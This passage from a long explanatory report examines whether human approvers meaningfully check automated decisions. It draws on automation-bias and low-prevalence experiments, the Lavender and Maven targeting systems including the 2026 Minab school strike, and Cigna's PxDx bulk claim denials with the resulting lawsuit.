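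The program's advice improved people's results overall, but they were much less accurate on the few pairs it got wrong. The percentages below are converted from the study's statistical estimates for a typical participant and pair of faces.

| Accuracy that participants were told | Correct when the program was right | Correct when the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |

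Some of the drop from left to right may not be due to trust, because faces that confuse a program may also confuse people. This does not explain the difference between the two rows, because the researchers rotated the labels so that every set of faces appeared under each one. Believing the higher figure made people worse at catching errors and helped them very little when the program was right.

The wording of an accuracy figure may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease with the help of a biased AI. The researchers told some that the AI was "80% correct", some that it was "20% wrong" and the rest nothing. The first two statements mean the same thing, but the "20% wrong" wording made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias. An intelligence unit may likewise be less watchful if it is told "90 percent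 accurate" than if it is told "3,700 wrong people".

A more accurate machine can still be the better choice when its approvers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one system gets 30 cases in 100 wrong and its approvers catch 18 of them, while a better system gets 10 wrong and its approvers catch two. The better system lets eight mistakes through instead of twelve. But its approvers contribute almost nothing, and an organisation that counts on them as a safeguard is mistaken. Approvers may also need higher pay to stay vigilant as the AI gets more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that Naito cites.

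### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss rare things without machine advice. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* and usually study it with visual searches, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent made people four times as likely to miss a target. The effect occurs in radiologists and airport screeners too.

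In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. All 57 students first worked through two blocks of 80 images in which half the cells were cancerous. For one group, the share then dropped to 10 percent for another twelve blocks, and the researchers told the students about the change. On average, these students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells.

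The officers reported that Lavender's error rate was also ten percent, so if analysts had opened every file, wrong nominations would have been about as rare as cancerous cells were for these students. The comparison is loose, because students can judge a blood cell at a glance, while an analyst can look up facts. Still, it suggests that a fuller review would have missed many errors, even if the analysts had the time and wanted to find them.

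Adding reviewers may not fix the problem. Epping and colleagues combined the judgments of seven students by majority vote, and the group missed more cancerous cells than the average student did. The arithmetic is simple for three reviewers. If each has a chance *p* of spotting the target, the chance that at least two of them spot it is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. A majority of people who usually miss something will miss it more often than one of them alone.

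In a chain of approvals, by contrast, any one person can stop the action. If two independent reviewers each catch 49 percent of the errors, together they catch 74 percent. This is an argument for the Israeli army's written procedure, in which an analyst makes the identification and an intelligence officer approves it. But the calculation holds only if the second reviewer looks at the evidence afresh, and people who work under the same conditions tend to miss the same things.

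Researchers disagree about the cause of the effect. One explanation is that people adjust sensibly to the odds. A student who knows that nine cells in ten are healthy will usually be right to say "healthy" when in doubt. Consistent with this, false alarms in the blood-cell experiments became rarer as misses became more common. This strategy works well when both mistakes are equally serious, but not when a miss kills a family. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) put more weight on attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of the displays, and stated their conclusion in the paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

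Extra time does not reliably solve the problem under either explanation. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Rewards for finding rare targets help somewhat, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* a target's rarity affected performance more than the reward did.

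### Workload and time pressure

The experimental evidence is mixed on whether busy people check machine advice less. An influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Lyell and Coiera later found automation bias in studies where people had only one task. It typically occurred in diagnosis rather than monitoring, and where the machine's advice took a lot of work to verify. They connect the bias with mental effort in general, though few of the studies they reviewed tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

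In a later experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants wrote prescriptions with software that warned them of errors but sometimes gave a false warning or omitted a needed one. People overlooked errors the software had missed and acted on false warnings. Contrary to expectations, interrupting them or making the task more complex did not change how often they did so. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors.

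More recent work has not settled the matter. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports simulations in which participants under heavier workload were less accurate when they had to take over from a highly automated system. An earlier study had not found this, and the new one did not replicate its findings on fatigue and trust. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* raises, but does not test, the possibility that busy operators stop keeping track of how reliable a machine is and rely on their earlier impression. If so, officers under pressure would be especially slow to notice that a lower threshold had made Lavender less accurate.

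The effect of time pressure is also hard to isolate. In the aircraft study, people relied on advice about three percentage points more in the harder rounds, but those rounds gave them both less time and a more obscured picture.

These results fit Lavender only loosely in any case, because B.'s quick checks would have taken up only a small part of his day.

### Where human review helped

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias*, a review focused on health care, that most research finds that people perform better overall with decision-support software, and that the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised. Some recent experiments show clear gains.

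The best result comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), in which software helped reviewers check court files. A court may issue a default judgment against a person who is sued over a debt and never responds, but someone should first check that the file meets each legal requirement, such as proof that the person agreed to the debt. With the software, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 percent, and they needed about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49 (the start and end points are calculated from the reported gains). The software cited passages in the file, so reviewers could test its answers against the document. Under these conditions, they could meaningfully check a requirement in well under a minute.

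Doctors gained less from AI advice in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Dermatologists classified 24 cases, and their accuracy rose from 63 percent to 65 percent after they saw an AI's advice. Correct advice raised accuracy by 3 percent and wrong advice lowered it by 7 percent, so the overall benefit depended on how often the AI was right.

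Reviewers who find errors also object to correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) asked education experts to review an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted mistakes in the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the mistakes, including 55 percent of the largest and 29 percent of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At those rates, reviewers given 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, would correctly refuse 44 and wrongly refuse 90 (this report's calculation). A superior who checked the refusals would find that about two in three were mistaken and might blame the reviewers, even though they had caught 44 people who should not be on the list.

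Rejecting a machine's advice can make decisions less accurate. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate. The researchers made some of them more concerned about how they appeared to others. These participants followed the AI less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points, to 78.2 percent.

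People who review an AI agent's multi-step work also have trouble knowing when they have checked enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants often expressed high confidence after missing a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

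### Comparing the experiments with Lavender

The experiments make it very believable that B.'s unit relaxed once Lavender had proved right most of the time. Something similar happened to the radiologists within ten mammograms. The face-matching study also suggests how the 90 percent figure could have made everyone who heard it less attentive, including the commanders who approved the policy.

But in nearly all these experiments, an attentive person could have found the mistake. The aircraft's wings were in the picture, and the proof of the debt was in the court file. B. could not have found most of Lavender's mistakes by listening to a voice, however closely he listened, so his approvals don't show how much he trusted the software.

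The experiments also did not test pressure from above. No participant had a superior who wanted more approvals, and nobody lowered a threshold when cases ran out. The participants' mistakes killed no one, and it is unclear whether deadly stakes would make people check more or less carefully. Fear of killing a family might make an officer far more careful than a student sorting cells, but months of approving deaths might make him less careful.

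Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory team experiments to study over-reliance caused by an organisation's procedures. Researchers could, for example, give two groups the same software with the same error rate, and tell one to examine each case and the other to adopt the software's list. Any difference in errors caught would be due to the instruction. A third group, free to examine cases but with a supervisor demanding more approvals, could show how pressure affects the number of errors caught when there is no order to adopt the list.

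## American targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

In most of those experiments, an approver could have found the mistake by looking carefully at the material on the screen. The American strike on a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, seems to have involved a different kind of mistake. It happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. According to officials familiar with the case, a military database still listed the site as part of a naval base, so anyone who relied on that entry would have repeated its mistake, however carefully they read it.

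### How the Maven Smart System works

American forces planned their strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage with image-recognition software. Google first held the contract but gave it up after more than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter. Palantir took over in 2019, according to *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (2026), a Guardian essay by Kevin T. Baker.

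Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The inputs include satellite and drone images, radar signals and electronic communications. Machine-learning software identifies objects in the images and gives each identification a confidence score. An analyst can turn a point on the map into a proposed target with three clicks, Baker writes, and the target then moves across the screen through columns that represent the stages of review. Maven recommends an aircraft or missile and a weapon to pair with it. An officer chooses from the ranked options, and Maven then either sends the target to another officer for approval or moves it on to execution, depending on who is using it. Baker pieced this together from product demonstrations and training material,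 so the account describes what the software can do and may not match how officers used it in Iran.

The military calls the sequence from finding a target to attacking it the *kill chain*. It has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven now sits between the first intelligence and the later reviews. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has given an assurance that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (Chatham House, *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare*, 2026).

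The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency is that a team of 20 using it in Scarlet Dragon, a series of army exercises, did as much targeting work as roughly 2,000 people did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The aim by 2024 was to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which Baker converts to one every 72 seconds for each soldier. These figures don't measure how many decisions were correct. Before Maven, operators had to move data by hand between eight or nine separate systems, and an army can drop that work without weakening any check. But some of the 2,000 people presumably spent their time examining evidence, and the comparison does not show who does that now.

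American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count of 8 April that Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The targets included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. This was an average of about 340 a day, somewhat below the roughly 430 a day that the Israeli army announced for its first weeks in Gaza. On the first day, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about 42 an hour, far below the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. But staff choose many targets before a war begins, so the number of strikes does not show how fast they worked.

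### What happened at Minab

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, satellite images show at least six hits inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, and another on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school beside it. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds.

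Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Bloomberg's figure is more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In March, an Iranian-American journalist objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed the numbers. That objection is much weaker now, because Airwars, which researches civilian deaths in war, has spent months gathering the names and ages of the dead from open sources. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that more than 100 schoolchildren were killed.

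Officers at Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data, people briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026). The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's database of potential targets. The school had once been part of the naval base, and a satellite image from 2013 shows a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and one from December 2025 shows dozens of people apparently playing in the yard.

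The change was also easy to find without satellite imagery. Online maps labelled the school, and it had a website with information about its pupils and teachers, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

An American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

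CNN reported in July that the targeting databases contained warnings that information about some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed review, according to three people familiar with the decisions. One of the databases, MARS, is a newer AI-powered platform that the Pentagon is building to replace the old one. A senior officer had to approve any site with such a warning before it could join the strike list, according to sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the report. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes on some of these sites, including the one at Minab. Two of the three people said the commanders did so for "expediency".

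The commanders were short of time because the Pentagon wanted targets quickly. Its leaders kept pressing junior officers for them, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Analysts first updated mobile and high-threat targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that fixed sites remained largely unverified. This order was defensible, since a launcher can move overnight and might fire at American troops, but it did not require anyone to attack the fixed sites before analysts had updated them.

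The backlog was probably much older than the war. In a Sky documentary, a former DIA analyst said that internal rules required staff to recheck developed targets every three to five years, but that records went years longer without review. He also said that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) report his testimony in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, but caution that nobody has yet substantiated it.

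Specialists in reducing civilian harm might also have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had built up teams of them after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams, and Central Command's shrank from ten people to one. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of the planning. Review by the team had become routine but was not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

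### The unpublished investigation

President Trump had blamed Iran for the strike, but in early March American officials said a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Hegseth announced a full investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised to share the truth. In May, Cooper said the case was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, but that the investigation was nearing its end (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026).

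Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the general had already submitted his findings in April. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the detailed review of all the intelligence on the strike that it would normally order after an important attack. An American official told Cohen that the general's investigation replaced that review, and attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the military. Cohen's more critical sources said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes avoid the same mistake.

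A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold their own report until after the November elections at the earliest. In late November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian item based on an article in The Atlantic, reported that there was still no official explanation of the strike.

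The Pentagon says publicly that the matter is under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians. The closest available account of the investigation's findings comes from officials involved in it, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They described a series of smaller failures, including old intelligence, a rushed timetable, cuts to civilian protection and too much reliance on AI.

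### The argument over AI's role

Early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which Palantir had connected to Maven in late 2024. Claude was already in the news because American forces had reportedly used it in capturing Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and because of a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about the use of AI in the strikes. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to "human error in wartime".

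The news site Semafor reached the same conclusion a week later. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed the thousands of people who compile target lists years before a war. Minab would have been a *deliberate target*, one that staff choose in advance from such a list. Reviewers would normally have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed something odd, they would commonly have used image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. The experts Albergotti consulted did not know whether anyone had requested that comparison.

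Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. This is plausible if the software is set up to look for such changes. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. But Maven had more than 150 data inputs at the time of the strike, and the site still passed through it.

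Bloomberg's later reporting suggests that the human list and the software both contributed to the strike. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the targets recommended for the first day. People were responsible for the wrong entry, but Maven helped them act on it quickly, since work on such lists that used to take hours took several minutes.

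Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why, and Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. Participants in the prescribing experiment made a similar mistake when they overlooked errors that the software had failed to catch. Staff could have made this mistake even if Palantir is right, since people can rely on a check that the manufacturer never promised.

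Baker thinks the debate about Claude missed the point. He says language models only help analysts search and summarise reports, while Maven's older technology does the important work. His main argument is that the organisation using the software has formal procedures that depend on people noticing when a case does not fit its category. Because the organisation cannot admit this, he argues, their work looks like delay, and reformers remove it to save time. He cites an air force study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when British officers led some shifts at the air operations centre. They reconsidered risks before approving strikes, and their shifts had no friendly fire incidents or significant collateral damage. The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so their slower pace may not fully explain these results.

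Baker writes that a search engine could have found the Minab school and that nobody was going to search "at 1,000 decisions an hour". That rate was a goal from an exercise. Spending half an hour checking each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets would have taken 500 hours, which 21 analysts could manage in two 12-hour days. Staff could also have checked only the sites with a warning about old data. The military had years to correct the entry before there was any time pressure.

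Baker wrote in March, before CNN and Bloomberg reported the warnings and the analyst's note. Those reports suggest that his explanation is only partly right. The people who notice exceptions had not all gone, since the analyst had recorded the change at Minab in 2019. The note did not reach the officers who built the strike list, and the commanders who could have acted on the database's warning chose not to. Tempo explains the commanders' choice much better than it explains why nobody transferred the note for seven years.

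Woodcock, whose work on Lavender appeared earlier, and Jessica Dorsey, also a legal scholar, likewise think the question of whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. They argue that AI-enabled systems allowed known weaknesses in the data to lead to strikes very quickly, while leaving less room for the verification that the laws of war require. In their view, people raise doubts and assess legality during the delays that such systems remove. They warn that if very fast targeting becomes normal, courts and armies may gradually come to expect a reasonable commander to check less. They also say that knowingly relying on outdated information is arguably reckless rather than accidental, because commanders should have known of the risk.

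The legal point about knowledge is better supported than the claim that AI caused the mistake. If CNN's sources are right, a commander who approved the site had received a warning, and he would have been just as responsible if the targets had come from a paper list. Showing that AI made the difference would require evidence that a slower process would have caught the mistake, and in at least one earlier war a slower process failed to catch one.

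### When every approver uses the same record

During the Kosovo war in 1999, the CIA proposed a strike on a Yugoslav government supply office in Belgrade. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps. They chose a building that the Chinese embassy had recently moved into, and the bombs killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew about the embassy's move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it. Baker takes the case from Jon Lindsay, a former navy intelligence officer who has studied targeting. Lindsay calls what happened "circular reporting", because each review relied on the one before, and the growing file made a single error look as if several people had confirmed it. An analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the strike but could not name a specific concern about collateral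 damage.

Lavender's approvers reportedly had about 20 seconds and a voice recording to check each target. The people who reviewed the Minab target may have had more time and used it properly, each for their own task. If a building is recorded as belonging to a Revolutionary Guards naval base, a lawyer will conclude that it is a lawful target, a weapons specialist will choose a suitable missile, and whoever estimates civilian harm will not count the children inside, because nothing in the record suggests there are any. They can all do their jobs well and still approve an attack on a school, without any model misjudging anything.

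Simple arithmetic shows why more approvers may not help. Suppose each approver has a chance *c* of catching a wrong entry by consulting independent evidence, and there are *n* approvers. Suppose also that for a share *s* of the wrong entries, all of them rely on the database alone and catch nothing. The share of wrong entries that gets through is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

The table uses an invented catch rate of 70 percent and shows how many of 100 wrong entries would get through.

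| Approvers | All use independent evidence | All rely on the database for half the entries | All rely on the database for every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 51 | 100 |
| 6 | Fewer than 1 | 50 | 100 |

In the middle column, going from three approvers to six catches only one more mistake. Giving all six more time to study the database would catch none. A single approver with the authority to stop the strike could have caught the mistake at Minab by spending a few minutes checking a current satellite image or an online map.

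The same calculation applies to an automated check. If the check compares a target's record with other entries based on that record, it will find them consistent even if the record is wrong. Palantir's new tool will therefore help with cases like Minab only to the extent that it uses information from other sources.

### What is still unknown about AI's role

Bloomberg's sources say that the site came out of Maven as a recommended first-day target, but they do not explain whether the software ranked it or staff did so using the software. It is also unclear whether Maven displayed the databases' warnings. If it left them out, later approvers could have seen an entry with no warning for a site that an earlier system had marked as unverified. If it displayed them, the approvers approved the site despite a warning on their screens, and it would be hard to say that they relied too much on the machine.

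The role of language models is also disputed. Baker says they do not detect targets. Klare writes that commanders can use Maven with Claude to generate and rank lists of targets by type. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated 2,000 of the about 5,000 targets that American forces attacked within 96 hours. Some of this disagreement may come from the word "generate". A chatbot that pulls every naval facility from a database generates a list without identifying anything new, and it would have copied the Minab entry with the rest. No published account establishes that Claude or Grok handled that entry.

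The Pentagon has not disclosed who approved the strike, how long the reviews took or how many of the first day's targets had the same warning about old data. Reviewers could have checked a few such targets in an afternoon. If there were hundreds, other strikes may also have hit buildings whose use had changed, and a strike on a warehouse or an empty office would have attracted much less attention than one on a school.

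## Doctors who signed insurance denials in bulk

The Pentagon has not said how long anyone spent reviewing the Minab target. Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, kept records of how quickly its doctors signed denials, and reporters have seen some of them. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had refused to pay more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

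Both figures come from internal company documents. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph that repeats the figures but offered none of its own. The lawsuit and later news articles took the numbers from ProPublica, so they are not independent confirmation.

### How PxDx works

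Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". An American medical bill carries one code for the treatment and another for the diagnosis. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. Software checks the two codes on the bill against this list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes into a batch of proposed denials for a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

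Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records and apply medical expertise. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed the batches electronically without opening a file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said, or a fifth of a second per patient. Cigna says it is "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. But Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

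The spreadsheet that reporters saw listed each doctor's cases. The table applies the 1.2-second average to the three doctors whose totals ProPublica published and compares it with an assumed five-minute review.

| | Denials in two months | Hours at 1.2 seconds each | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 121,000 | 40 | 10,100 |
| Second doctor | 80,000 | 27 | 6,700 |
| Third doctor | 63,000 | 21 | 5,300 |
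| All doctors | 300,000 | 100 | 25,000 |

The busiest doctor would have needed about an hour per working day. Reviewing every claim for five minutes would have taken about 75 doctors working full time, and Muney said manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

### Why cheap denials led to more denials

Former executives said that denying a claim in the ordinary way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the bill for a cheap test. Before PxDx, Cigna therefore paid many small claims without examining them.

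According to a company presentation from 2014, Cigna was considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time it paid every claim for this test. Officials estimated that with the test on the list, Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They also expected "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

The saving comes to about $135 per refused claim. If an individual review really cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna would have lost money by reviewing these claims properly and refusing them. The required review had limited denials partly because it was expensive, and signing in batches removed that expense. Some of the new denials may have been medically correct, but most would not have been worth the expense of having a doctor read the file.

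### When a batch signature is reasonable

In its public reply, Cigna describes PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster. It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and the software automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. Denials through PxDx make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna's claims. Cigna says the check happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it, and a doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code.

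These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims checked, the software handled about five million claims in those two months. But the 94 percent figure does not show whether Cigna was right to refuse the rest, which were the only claims that required a doctor. Faster payment also does not explain the decision on the nerve test, since Cigna was already paying for it without review.

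The stronger part of Cigna's defence is that some denials need no new medical judgment. Suppose a panel of doctors has carefully decided which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. If a bill lists none of them, a doctor who spends five minutes reading it may add nothing to the software's check. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a critique in the trade publication RACmonitor, points out that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, and many private insurers also have rules linking tests to diagnoses.

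A doctor can reasonably sign denials in a batch if the rule is sound and the codes contain every fact that could change the answer, or if the letter says only that the bill lacked a qualifying code. Cigna's letters told patients that a test was "not medically necessary", which is a judgment about the patient, and a doctor signed it. ProPublica makes the same distinction for Medicare and Medicaid, which it says automatically stop wrongly coded claims but do not reject claims on medical grounds in that way. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna acknowledged using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

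Codes can also be missing, wrong or too crude. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay about $350 for the blood test, although the test confirmed the deficiency. RACmonitor objects that ProPublica did not report which diagnosis codes his doctor had sent to the laboratory, so the mismatch may have come from the paperwork. That is a fair criticism of the article, but a medical director who signed denials in batches and saw only a mismatch could not tell a billing error from an unnecessary test.

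### Appeal as a second check

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency would have been hard to document without a test. He then used his right to an outside review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

An appeal can get someone to read the patient's record, which the doctor who signed the denial did not do. But the patient or doctor has to object first, and Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing the system, described the insurer's incentive as "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" The lawsuit makes a similar accusation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna health giant accused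 of improperly rejecting thousands of patient claims*.

A low appeal rate does not show that the denials were correct, because many people will pay a few hundred dollars to avoid months of letters. It also does not show that patients were harmed and didn't complain, because Cigna says providers in its network should not bill patients for a test refused through PxDx, and a patient who never gets a bill has little reason to appeal.

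ProPublica does not give the share of PxDx appeals that succeed, and that share would not show how often the denials were wrong. Suppose 5 percent of the 300,000 denials led to appeals and 80 percent of those appeals succeeded (the success rate is invented). Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials, or 4 percent of the total. The 285,000 denials that nobody appealed might all have been correct, or most of them might have been wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so applying the 80 percent to everyone would be a mistake. Some reversals would also result from a corrected code or a new document, which the first doctor could not have seen. To learn how often PxDx was wrong, Cigna would have to draw a random sample of all denials, appealed or not, and have doctors read the files.

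### Regulators and the federal lawsuit

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that the system as described raised "some red flags". Maryland law requires medical directors to be objective and flexible in each case, and the regulator thought this would be difficult if they were only rubber-stamping the software's output. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that other state commissioners and members of Congress also raised concerns. Two organisations that accredit health insurers opened investigations, and a congressional committee asked Cigna for its internal memoranda on whether PxDx was legal. One former executive had told ProPublica that colleagues feared a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved the idea.

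Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) argued that the patients had misunderstood PxDx and had not identified any benefit that their insurance plans owed them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

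Cigna won on several points. It submitted evidence that it had not used PxDx to deny the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. The plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so the judge dismissed those three people's challenges to the system. He also dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because none had cited plan terms covering the treatment. He allowed them to amend their complaint.

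The challenge to the review itself survived. The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, using PxDx. The judge held that the promise could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of an existing California law that barred anyone but a competent licensed professional from denying a claim as medically unnecessary. He added that at the plaintiffs' figure of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could not even have overseen the algorithm.

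At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna's doctors behaved as alleged. It does reject the argument that a doctor's click alone is enough.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing names only two remaining plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. They proposed to ask the court in late October to let them represent other patients as a class, and the court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. Testimony and documents from these cases could reveal what the doctors saw on their screens, which the published accounts describe only in part.

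### California's new law

In September 2024, California passed SB 1120, a law on the use of software in these reviews. It covers AI, algorithms and any "other software tool", according to DLA Piper's *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024). It would therefore hardly matter whether PxDx is an algorithm or, as Cigna insists, only matches codes. The law also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna uses PxDx.

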